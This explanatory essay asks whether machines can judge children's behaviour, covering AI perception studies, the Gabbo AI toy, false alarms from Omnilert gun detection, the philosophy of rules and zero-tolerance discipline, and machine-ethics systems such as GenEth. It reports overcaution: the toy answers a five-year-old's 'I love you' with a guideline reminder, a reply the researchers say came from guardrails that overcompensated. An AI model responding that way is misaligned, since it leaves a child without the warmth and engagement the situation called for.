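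The pathologists recognised the model's categories as similar to the ones they use in their own notes, but they distinguished between describing visible cues and making a clinical judgement. The model had no information about the child's history or development, or about the purpose of the therapy. Parents who saw a softened version of the analysis found some of it accurate but "textbook-like", and wanted it to allow for their child's temperament, mood and daily routine. In inverse planning terms, the parents had much better information about how likely each explanation was before observing the behaviour. The study was exploratory and gives no accuracy figures, so it can't show how often the model and the pathologists agreed.

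### How far newer models might change the results

These studies are poor evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Prescott and colleagues used open models that are small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Shen and colleagues included leading commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but newer models have since overtaken them.

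The limited evidence on whether more capable models would do better is mixed. In the science lessons, asking models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's score on transcripts by 5.5 points but lowered the score of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, by 5.4. This suggests that reasoning ability helps with the task. But the 27-billion-parameter model in the clinical study did no better on conversation than one a third of its size, and an open model beat the commercial ones on the science clips.

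Mistakes like "I'm cookie" should become rarer as speech recognition improves, and more capable models should apply coding rules more faithfully. Greater capability may not help when the machine never receives the information it needs. Neither a model nor a person could work out from a set of coordinates that the teacher has just told everyone to look left. The machine would need more of what a teacher knows, which means recording children more and keeping longer records of them.

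None of the four studies measured how well a model can tell what a child intended. They dealt with attention, teaching practices, speech patterns and the quality of an interaction. The strong form of Sharkey's premise, that machines cannot tell what a child intended, goes beyond this evidence. A weaker version, that nobody has shown they can do it reliably, still looks right.

### Under-fives and a talking toy

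Machines already respond to small children at home, whether or not anyone has tested how well they understand children. Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre of the University of Cambridge studied Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive. Sim says in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns* that it contains a voice-activated chatbot developed by OpenAI. CHIA, a Cambridge AI centre that Gibson helps to direct, dates Gibson and Goodacre's report to 13 March in *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026).

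The researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent. They kept the study small so that they could watch the play closely. The study can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how common they are across all children or toys.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a three-year-old telling an AI toy "I'm sad". The toy replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot", and suggested that they keep the fun going. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* adds that the toy had misheard the boy as saying "you're sad", which explains the apparent lack of sympathy, since the reply is a reasonable answer to that. The child still got no comfort, and the researchers note that the toy may have signalled that his sadness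 didn't matter.

When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Neither account mentions any mishearing. Gibson told Dezeen that the toy's guardrails, the restrictions its makers put on what it can say, may have overcompensated. If so, the toy could have recognised the child's affection, and the fault would lie in its choice of response, which can be wrong even when perception and interpretation are right. Gibson didn't think the toy should say it loved the child back. She suggested that it might say how sweet that was, explain that it was a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug, though she wanted to try this with families first.

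Pretend play caused a different problem for the toy. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It had apparently recognised the words but not that the child was pretending. Most adults would have played along and pretended to unwrap the present.

The toy also sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and ignored children who interrupted it. Several children became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to be listening. The University of Cambridge also reports that most of the parents and educators thought such toys could help children's communication skills. Goodacre worried that children might tell the toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and then get comfort from neither.

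### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

An AI toy's mistake usually affects one conversation. Schools also use AI to monitor thousands of pupils for signs of danger, and even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms there.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 observations, 20 of which show real incidents. It detects 90% of the real incidents (18) and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other 980 cases (49). Only 18 of its 67 alerts, or 27%, are right. A teacher who assumed that a "90% accurate" system was right nine times in ten would often accuse innocent children. For nine in ten alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

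The result depends on how rare the incidents are. If there were 200 real incidents in the 1,000, the same system would produce 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alerts would be correct. A machine might therefore be fairly good at noticing common behaviour, such as children talking over the teacher, but bad at noticing something rarer, such as a child about to hurt someone.

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a system that searches camera images for objects that look like guns. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a pupil at Kenwood High School, was sitting outside with friends after football practice, eating a packet of Doritos. According to his account in The Baltimore Banner, he had put the empty packet in his pocket when police officers arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the packet.

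The software had made a perceptual mistake. According to The Baltimore Banner, a state inspector general later found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with something sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. The company also blamed the lighting and the look of the packet. Its staff had checked the image and also thought it showed a gun. Allen saw the picture afterwards and said it looked like a bag of chips.

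Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that the district's safety staff corrected the mistake quickly. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and they had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could easily miss the cancellation message.

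A few weeks later, WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported another alert in the same county, at Parkville High School. Staff moved students while police searched the building and found no weapon.

Allen and three other students sued the company, the county and school and police officials in November 2026. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, the students want a court to stop the county using such systems until it has proper procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations. The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains why the inspector general's figures don't quite show that. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Over two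 years, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school district required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required notifying the police.

But some of the remaining alerts were for replica weapons, or for objects that did deserve a closer look. Software that flags a toy gun is working roughly as designed. It cannot tell whether the child is playing, and the company says that it detects only objects. The head of school safety in Charles County, also in Maryland, told The Baltimore Banner that his district had had no false positives with the same system. He also described contacting the parents of children whom it had flagged with toy weapons, so he evidently did not count those alerts as false. His district sends alerts only to the security team, who find out what is happening before involving the police.

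Omnilert could reduce false alarms by making its software flag only the clearest images, but it would then miss more guns. Matthews reports that a student injured in a shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing the company because its system allegedly failed to detect the gunman's weapon. No court has ruled on that claim. The right balance depends on what happens after an alert. If someone who knows the pupils takes a quick look, false alarms do little harm even when they are most of the alerts, but sending armed officers to a boy who has been eating crisps can do much more.

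The same arithmetic applies to software that scans pupils' messages for threats, because nearly all messages are harmless. This software avoids problems with lighting and camera angles because it receives the words as the pupil typed them, but it still has to infer whether "I'm going to kill him" is about a classmate or a character in a game.

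## Why written rules fail in particular cases

A machine that can't tell what a child intended might still follow a rule about what the child did. Most nurseries have a rule against hitting, and staff often need such rules. *Direct Observations of Office Disciplinary Referrals for Aggressive and Other Disruptive Behaviors* reports that physical aggression accounted for more than a third of the incidents for which staff sent a child to the office in the elementary schools it describes. A programmer could store the rule as "a child who hits another child sits out for five minutes", and the machine would then only have to recognise a blow. Sharkey's fourth premise is that preset rules are inadequate, because programmers can't foresee enough of what children will do.

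### What goes wrong with "no hitting"

Suppose Oscar and Ruth are playing tag, and Oscar tags her hard between the shoulder blades. It isn't clear whether this counts as hitting, because the word is vague. The programmer could define a hit as contact above a certain force, but that would include Oscar's enthusiastic tag and miss a light, spiteful slap.

An eighteen-month-old who whacks Ruth with a wooden spoon has hit her by any definition, but making him sit out for five minutes would be silly because he would have no idea why. The rule needs an exception for toddlers, and probably others for play fights and self-defence.

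Rules can also conflict. Amina's school tells older children to look after younger ones. If a bigger boy has her little brother by the throat and no adult is near, she may have to hit the boy to get him off. The programmer could rank protecting someone above not hitting, but that ranking would also let Amina hit a boy who had only taken her brother's hat. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought people have to weigh such duties against each other case by case.

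Written rules also fail in situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a new boy may have a tic that makes his arm shoot out several times an hour and sometimes hit the child beside him. An exception is easy to write once a teacher has met him, but until then a machine applying a rule against hitting would punish him every time for something he can't help.

Many of the exceptions also require the machine to judge intention, which the rule seemed to avoid. Hitting in self-defence means hitting to stop an attack, so the machine has to know what the child was trying to do. Sharkey cites a military example that Andreas Matthias used against Arkin's ethical governor. The rules of engagement for Kosovo let soldiers open fire on someone who "is about to commit an act which endangers life", if there was no other way to prevent it. The rule is short, but a machine could not apply it without interpreting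 what people were about to do.

### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about why written rules fail in particular cases, mostly using one example. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that a general word has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. He later called this the "open texture" of rules.

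1. A rule that covers many cases has to use general words.
2. General words have doubtful instances as well as clear ones, and a definition only replaces them with other general words.
3. In a doubtful case the words don't settle the answer, so whoever applies the rule has to settle it some other way, for instance by asking what the rule is for.

So no written rule decides every case in advance.

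Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that the trouble extends beyond doubtful cases. Suppose some residents want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule is probably not meant to keep out war memorials. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020) gives a similar objection, that someone who applied a fixed list of a vehicle's features might let helicopters land in the park and keep wheelchairs out. Hart answered that such critics exaggerate, because most laws are clear in most cases, which is why people find them fairly easy to follow.

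Both points apply to hitting. Most blows in a nursery are probably clear enough for Hart's answer to hold, and a machine with a decent camera could deal with many of them. The toddler with the spoon is more like Fuller's truck, because his action clearly counts as hitting but falls outside the rule's purpose. A machine given only the wording of the rule would have no basis for treating his case as doubtful. How much this matters depends on how common such cases are.

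### Whether good judgement could be written down at all

Hart was writing about the wording of rules. Some philosophers go further and argue that rules cannot capture the knowledge of how to treat people well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes the dispute between particularists, who oppose giving moral principles a central place, and generalists, who think morality is best understood through them.

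John McDowell, who inspired many particularists without usually calling himself one, argued that written rules cannot capture everything a virtuous person knows. A kind teacher, for example, can tell what kindness requires even in situations quite unlike any she has met. However carefully someone wrote her knowledge down as rules, there would eventually be a case in which she could see that following them mechanically was wrong, even though she had not changed her mind about anything. On his account, she gets things right because she "sees situations in a certain distinctive way", which she has learned from upbringing and experience.

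People can see an answer at once even when there are rules behind it, which weakens this argument. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend generalism, point out that a fluent speaker just sees that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. A second problem is that McDowell relies on Wittgenstein's ideas about what it takes to follow any rule. If those ideas show that kindness can't be codified, they seem to show the same for every other concept, including "chair". Machines already recognise chairs well enough, so being uncodifiable in that sense would not stop them from recognising kindness.

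Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, has a different argument, which starts from a claim about reasons called holism.

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.
2. So a principle that a given feature always counts in favour is liable to be false.
3. So good moral thinking does not depend on having a supply of such principles.

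Oscar's enjoyment is usually a reason to let him carry on, but if he enjoys making Ruth cry, his enjoyment makes things worse. Dancy separates reasons from the conditions that affect them. A remark's humour may be a reason to make it only if the listeners will appreciate it. The humour may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and a stronger reason if everybody is too gloomy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he calls moral principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

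McKeever and Ridge reply that holism is compatible with principles, because the conditions may follow a pattern. "A child's enjoyment is a reason to let him carry on, unless he is enjoying someone else's distress" is a principle, and it allows the same feature to count differently in different cases. Dancy answered that if holism is true, any principles that fit would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge deny this. If goodness were simply pleasure without malice, for instance, it would be no accident that malicious pleasures are not good.

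The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a positive argument for principles. People with practical wisdom can judge new cases reliably, and McKeever and Ridge argue that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations affect one another in regular ways. Critics think this overrates wise people, who may also fail when a situation is entirely new. The generalists seem right that holism alone does not rule out principles, but a principle that included every condition might be far too long to write.

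### Rules that hold by default

Rules can be kept short if they hold unless something interferes. Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat moral generalisations this way. On their view, lying is wrong in normal conditions, but that generalisation no longer applies in a game where deceiving each other is part of the fun. The same could be said of a rule against hitting during a pillow fight.

The philosopher John Horty has worked out a logic for rules of this kind. It has a set of facts, a set of default rules and an order of priority among the rules. A default comes into play when its condition is met, and it loses to any higher-ranking default that is also in play and conflicts with it. Other rules can take a default out of play altogether. For hitting, three rules might be:

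- **Correct:** if a child hits another child, correct the child who hit.
- **Play:** if they have agreed to a play fight, don't correct either of them. This ranks above Correct.
- **Stop:** if either child has asked to stop, ignore Play.

If the machine is told only that Oscar hit Ruth, it corrects him. If it is then told that they had agreed to a play fight, Play outranks Correct and it leaves them alone. If it is then told that Ruth had asked him to stop, Play no longer applies and it corrects him. In ordinary deductive logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but here each new fact reverses the decision. The agreement to play matters in one case and not in the other, much as holism allows, and a short program can handle this.

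Defaults are practical because the machine can assume that things are normal until it has evidence that they aren't, without first ruling out every possible exception. For the same reason, it would go on correcting the boy with the tic until somebody added a rule about him. Defaults handle exceptions and conflicts well if the programmer knows about them, but they don't make "hit" any less vague or identify exceptions that nobody foresaw.

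### Knowing which facts matter

A programmer who writes these rules also has to decide which facts the machine should look for. If a child hits someone, his age matters but the colour of his socks does not, unless the children are playing a game in which red socks chase blue socks. Almost any fact could matter in some situation. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in just over a million ways, and thirty in more than a billion, so nobody could write a response to each combination. A machine that considered every fact in order to dismiss the irrelevant ones would never finish and act.

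People generally notice what is relevant without going through everything else, but it is hard to write down how they do it. Philosophers call this the frame problem, a name that comes from a narrower puzzle John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted a program that used logic to work out the effects of actions, and they found that it also had to be told what each action left unchanged. If Oscar picks up a block, for example, the program must be told that the windows are still shut and Ruth is still wearing her coat. Logicians have since found workable ways to deal with this narrower puzzle.

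Sharkey raises a similar difficulty with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. She asks how a robot could foresee all the consequences of its actions, or even recognise harm. The philosopher James Moor, whom she discusses, expected machines' lack of common sense and knowledge of the world to be a major barrier to their reasoning about ethics. He was more hopeful than she is, and wanted researchers to keep trying.

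### Three claims about rules

These arguments tend to run together three claims that need separating:

- No adequate rule exists.
- Nobody can write an adequate rule in advance.
- No machine can act well without an adequate rule.

McDowell's and Dancy's arguments support the claim that no adequate rule exists. Sharkey needs only the weaker claim that nobody can write an adequate rule in advance, because her premise is about what programmers can anticipate. Her premise could be true even if the generalists were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that help people to decide. "Buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success in the stock market but doesn't help anyone decide what to buy today. Similarly, "treat each child as he or she deserves" may have no exceptions, but a programmer couldn't turn it into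 instructions for a machine.

Whether anyone can write good enough rules in advance depends on the job. The rules for a machine that plays a counting game with one child could be nearly complete, but those for a machine in charge of a playground could not. A programmer might add "in any other case, fetch an adult", which would help if the machine could recognise an unusual case. But the boy with the tic looks like any other child hitting someone, so the machine would apply the ordinary rule.

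Anyone who concludes from the failure of rules that machines can't judge children also has to defend the claim that no machine can act well without an adequate rule, which is not part of the fourth premise. McDowell's argument makes that claim harder to defend. If he is right, good teachers manage without an adequate set of rules, so the critic has to explain why only people can do this. Sharkey's explanation is her separate premise about the biological basis of morality. Without some such explanation, the failure of preset rules counts only against machines that rely on them, and leaves open systems that pick up norms from large amounts of text.

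### What happened when schools used strict rules

Schools have already tried having people apply fixed rules to children. Many American schools adopted "zero tolerance" policies in the early 1990s, borrowing the term from drug enforcement. *Are Zero Tolerance Policies Effective in the Schools?*, a 2008 report by an American Psychological Association task force, describes these policies as imposing predetermined consequences "regardless of the gravity of behavior, mitigating circumstances, or situational context", which is very close to what a simple machine would do.

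The task force describes a ten-year-old girl who found a small knife that her mother had put in her lunchbox for cutting an apple. She handed it to her teacher at once, and the school expelled her for possessing a weapon. Another school expelled a teenager for talking on his phone to his mother, a soldier in Iraq, whom he had not spoken to for 30 days. Both pupils had done what the rule described, so tighter wording alone would not obviously have helped. As with Fuller's truck, the rule applied to a case that its purpose did not require it to cover.

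The task force found no evidence that fixed penalties had made discipline more consistent, as supporters had hoped. Suspension rates varied widely between schools, and this seemed to depend as much on the schools and their staff as on how pupils behaved. Suspended pupils tended to misbehave more afterwards, and schools that suspended more pupils tended to have a worse atmosphere and lower achievement.

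This evidence against rules is weaker than it looks. The task force said that surprisingly little data tested zero tolerance directly, and that the links between suspension and school atmosphere and achievement did not establish cause. Schools with more trouble may suspend more pupils. Much of the research was also about suspension, which may be a bad punishment whether a rule requires it or a head teacher chooses it. The task force did not want to abolish rules, either. It recommended defining offences carefully, matching penalties to their seriousness, giving staff more room to consider circumstances, and keeping zero tolerance for the gravest acts.

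Some rules restrain the adults instead, and by 2019, 17 states had restricted or banned suspensions (Education Week, 2023). In Charlotte, North Carolina, a reform limited suspensions from kindergarten to second grade, when children are roughly five to eight. *Ending Early Grade Suspensions* (2024) found that it cut the likelihood of suspension by 56% and the gap between Black and white pupils by 79%, without any measurable effect on overall test scores or recorded misbehaviour. The gap would have narrowed by only 56% if suspensions had fallen by the same proportion for everyone, so Black pupils must have benefited disproportionately. New York City ended suspensions for non-violent disorder in middle schools in 2012. *Discipline Reform, School Culture, and Student Achievement* (Martin, 2023) found that maths scores in the more affected schools there rose by 0.05 standard deviations relative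 to others, and reading scores by 0.03. These gains are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the fear that classes would descend into chaos.

Philadelphia had less success. In 2012–13 it limited suspensions for non-violent misconduct and gave principals more discretion over serious cases. *Rolling Back Zero Tolerance* reports only a modest fall in the suspensions the reform targeted. Mathematica's *The Academic and Behavioral Consequences of Discipline Policy Reform* adds that the fall did not last, that most schools did not comply with the ban, and that racial disproportionality rose across the district. In their foreword to the Fordham Institute's edition of that study, David Griffith and Amber Northern complain that such bans restrict teachers' and principals' discretion, as zero tolerance did.

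A rule against suspending six-year-olds is easier to get right than a rule about when to punish them, because nobody has to work out what the child meant. The same would be true of a rule that a machine must never lock a child in a room. Such rules could make a machine safer, but it would still need a way to decide what to do instead.

### Subjective and objective offences

If rules reduce unfairness, unfairness should be worst where adults have the most discretion. American researchers have tested this by comparing the reasons teachers give for sending pupils to the office. Staff can establish an objective offence, such as smoking, from what happened. For a subjective offence, such as disrespect, they must judge the pupil's manner or attitude.

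Skiba (2002) examined a year of records from 19 middle schools with about 11,000 pupils in a mainly urban district. Black pupils averaged 1.90 referrals to the office and white pupils 1.09. Among pupils with at least one referral, almost the same proportion of each group's referrals ended in suspension (32% and 33%), so the gap in suspensions came largely from referrals made in the classroom. White pupils were more likely to be referred for smoking, leaving without permission, vandalism or obscene language, and Black pupils for disrespect, excessive noise, threats or loitering.

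The contrast is suggestive, but the lists don't separate cleanly, because deciding what counts as obscene also takes judgement. The differences were also small, so knowing why a pupil had been referred would barely help anyone guess the pupil's race. Most importantly, the researchers had no observations of what the pupils did, so they could not rule out differences in behaviour.

Girvan, Gion and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 1,154,686 pupils in 1,824 schools in *The relative contribution of subjective office referrals to racial disproportionality in school*. They found that racial disparities in subjective referrals explained the vast majority of the variation in overall disparity. This is good evidence that discretion matters, although objective referrals may also have shown disparities.

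In *Troublemakers?*, Liu, Penner and Gao (2023) could also see which teacher had made each referral in a Californian district. Fewer than 80 teachers, the top 5% of those who referred anyone in a given year, made 34.8% of all referrals over four years. Among pupils who had been referred at least once, including these teachers roughly doubled the gap between Black and white pupils, from about 1.6 referrals to 3.4. Offences such as defiance and disruption, which Liu and colleagues stress are more open to bias, accounted for 2.0 of that 3.4, or 59%, which is close to their 57% share of all referrals.

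Discretion continues after the referral. Brookings' *Disciplinary referrals, teachers, and the sources of racial disciplinary disproportionalities* reports that referrals of Black pupils were more likely to lead to suspension than those of white pupils, even after researchers allowed for differences in background and past behaviour. That conflicts with what Skiba found in the 19 middle schools.

These studies may help to explain why zero tolerance did not make discipline fairer. Even when the penalty for defiance is fixed, a teacher still has to decide whether a muttered reply was defiance. Jane Lincove, a public policy professor, told Education Week that a recorded infraction is not necessarily "an objective description of the student's behavior". Someone building a machine to judge behaviour would face the same problem. They could fairly easily write rules about smoking or leaving the building,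 but a rule about disrespect would need a human judgement or a machine's imitation of one.

### Why keep imperfect rules

Schauer, a legal scholar and one of the best-known defenders of rules, accepts that they sometimes give the wrong answer. A rule is a generalisation, so it will fit some cases badly. But a teacher who is free to depart from it whenever it seems wrong will also depart from it when it is right, perhaps because she is angry or fond of the child.

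Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 5 cases out of 100. A teacher with discretion corrects 4 of those 5, but wrongly departs from the rule in 8 of the other 95. She makes 9 mistakes, while following the rule would have led to 5. If she wrongly departed from it only twice, she would make 3 mistakes, and discretion would be better. These invented figures show why a few absurd cases, such as the apple knife, can't settle whether a rule is worth having.

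Generalists make a related point about special pleading, the habit of finding reasons why one's own case is different. A teacher who has settled the rule in advance may find it harder to excuse her favourite pupil. Dancy thinks the remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. That seems optimistic for a teacher with thirty children in the room. But particularists are right that some people cling to a rule when the facts obviously call for something else.

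The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites research comparing rules with expert judgement in fields outside ethics, much of which suggests that the rules do better. Those comparisons include predictions in medicine and psychology, which researchers can later check against what happened, but they can't so easily check whether Oscar deserved his telling-off.

Rules make adults more predictable too. Brad Hooker argues that people need to anticipate one another to cooperate, and a child who knows how adults will respond to hitting can take that into account. Dancy replies that people can predict a sensible person's decisions without any rules. Perhaps they can when they know the person well, but a child starting at a new school doesn't know the teachers yet. But rules with enough exceptions to be fair may not make adults predictable. A five-year-old can remember "no hitting", but probably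 not a version with exceptions for tag, toddlers, self-defence and tics.

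## Machines that weigh duties in care

A rule-following machine would find it hard to judge Amina for hitting a bigger boy to get him off her brother, because two duties conflict. Researchers in machine ethics met the same difficulty in hospitals and care homes. For example, a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine may have to choose between a patient's health and their wish to be left alone. From the mid-2000s, several groups tried to build machines that could make such choices.

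### Kinds of moral machine

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished top-down from bottom-up approaches. A top-down designer starts with an ethical theory and works out what a computer would need to apply it. A bottom-up designer lets the machine try things out and rewards it for behaving well, so that any principles emerge from the training. Both approaches are difficult. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, so a machine built on it would have to foresee those consequences, which Sharkey doubted a robot could do, and decide how good they were. A bottom-up machine needs somebody to set its rewards, as Riedl and Harrison's did.

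James Moor, the philosopher who worried about machines' lack of common sense, sorted them by how ethics enters into what they do:

- **Ethical impact agents** have moral effects. Moor's example was the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the use of boys as slaves to ride the camels.
- **Implicit ethical agents** behave well because of how someone designed them, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
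- **Explicit ethical agents** hold a representation of ethical considerations and use it to decide what to do.
- **Full ethical agents** make moral judgements and can justify them, as adult humans do.

A robot nanny with a built-in ban on locking children in rooms would be an implicit ethical agent. Moor wanted researchers to work on explicit ethical agents, which he still called futuristic in 2007.

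### Duties that can be overridden

Susan Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, set out to build an explicit ethical agent. They took their theory from W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. If Amina's father has promised to take her swimming but her brother needs to go to hospital, he should break the promise. He still owes her an explanation, because he had a duty to take her.

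Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, prefer Ross's theory of several duties to theories with a single supreme duty because it can combine concern for consequences with other obligations. But Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority when they conflict. His followers say the answer is intuitively obvious in particular cases. In Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons object that people's intuitions differ, and that people tend to stress whichever duty lets them do what they want. They proposed to collect cases on which ethicists agree and have a computer find a principle that fits them all. The duties would come from a theory and the weighing from examples, so the approach is partly top-down and partly bottom-up, although Sharkey classes it as top-down.

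Their first system of this kind, MedEthEx (2006), addressed whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program learned a principle from cases that people had already judged. Under this principle, the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, for instance because of confusion or pressure from relatives, if accepting it would do any harm or lose the patient a large benefit. The principle gives no reason to challenge a fully autonomous refusal, however much harm it would do.

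EthEl applied the method to a robot that reminds older people to take their medicine. The Andersons ran a version of EthEl on Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to UConn Today, the learned principle determined how often the robot should remind someone and when it should notify an overseer, such as a doctor. MedEthEx and EthEl started with a fixed list of duties, but GenEth, the program that followed, builds its list from scratch by questioning an ethicist.

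### The patient who refuses a dose

In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson (2013) analyse the reminder case, in which a patient has refused a dose and the robot can either notify the overseer or not. They score each action on each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

In the opening case, the patient will be harmed without the medicine. Notifying scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting the patient's autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. The ethicist says the robot should notify. GenEth then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives +2 for preventing harm and −2 for respecting autonomy.

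In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist says the robot should leave the patient alone. In the case after that, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist says to notify. GenEth finds a contradiction, because both cases score +1 for benefit and have the same score for autonomy. It prompts the ethicist to change one of the answers or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist decides that the larger benefit should score 2.

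The table gives the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying.

| If the patient misses the dose | Right action | Preventing harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient comes to harm | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| The patient loses a small benefit | Don't notify | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| The patient loses a large benefit | Notify | 0 | +4 | −2 |

GenEth learns from such cases by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It creates the incorrect examples by swapping the two actions in each case.

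1. Start with a principle so general that it prefers every action to every other.
2. Raise the minimum difference required on each duty, one step at a time, until the principle no longer covers any incorrect example.
3. If this leaves out some correct examples, add an alternative clause for them and repeat the process.

From these three cases it learned to prefer one action to another if:

Δharm ≥ 1, or Δbenefit ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

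Δ is the preferred action's score on a duty minus the other action's score, and a higher harm score means the action prevents more harm. The threshold for benefit is 3 because the principle must exclude the small benefit (2) and include the large one (4). The robot notifies the overseer if missing the dose would cause harm or lose a large benefit, and otherwise accepts the refusal.

The Andersons then added a case in which a patient doesn't answer a reminder about a medicine of small benefit. The ethicist wanted the overseer to know, but the scores matched those of the patient who had refused a small benefit, so GenEth reported another contradiction. The ethicist resolved it by adding a duty to maximise interaction. The program can detect that a duty is missing from its list, but a person has to identify it.

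Simple weights would also have given the right answer in all three cases in the table, for example by multiplying the differences in harm by 4, benefit by 2 and autonomy by 3, then adding the results. The Andersons say they proved in 2006 that fixed weights can't capture every relationship between duties. A possible reason is that the MedEthEx principle rules out a challenge when the patient is fully autonomous, regardless of the harm or benefit involved.

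Their method also lets people check the machine's reasons. Each clause comes from judgements about particular cases, so a robot that has called a nurse can report which clause applied and which judgements produced it.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine the robot EthEl working in an assisted living home. A resident who is busy talking puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this and continues its rounds. Later it reminds him again, and he ignores it. By then he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, so the robot fetches a nurse. The robot relies on a doctor for the information that the pain is coming.

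### Testing GenEth

Anderson and Anderson (2014) tested the principles of their program, GenEth, on 28 dilemmas about medicine reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take control from the driver. Five ethicists answered the same questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. On every dilemma, a majority gave the same answer as the program. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to keep trying to change a patient's mind about treatment.

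The result is less impressive than it looks, partly because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without those answers, the agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. GenEth's dilemmas offer two actions, so guessing would produce about 50% agreement. GenEth had also learned from about 60% of the cases in the test. On those, the test shows whether other ethicists share the judgements that went into the program, but not whether the program can handle a new case.

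The test also did not check whether a robot could turn a situation into the scores for each duty that GenEth requires. The Andersons thought that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would improve agreement, but a robot in a care home would have nobody to point out those features.

One of the driving cases shows how much depends on this step. A driver is speeding, which would normally favour letting the car take over, but he is taking a passenger to hospital, so the right answer is to leave him in control. The car can infer his intention because he has set the satellite navigation for a hospital. Children rarely provide such convenient evidence of what they intend.

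The driving principle, which GenEth learned from six cases, also has a gap. One clause ranks an action higher if it better keeps the car in its lane, and another ranks an action higher if it better avoids a collision. Suppose a driver swerves to miss a child, and taking control from the driver would keep the car in its lane but hit the child. The principle then ranks each action above the other. The Andersons say that more cases would refine the principle, and GenEth would correct this problem if an ethicist entered the case, but someone has to think of the case first, as with the boy with the tic.

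### A robot that predicts falls

Alan Winfield's robot, which kept other robots out of a hole, predicts what will happen and picks the least dangerous outcome. It has no list of duties. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole, and scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
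|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right and bump into the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all its options are equally safe for the person, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it chooses the option that puts the person in the least danger, so here it turns right, even though this means a bump.

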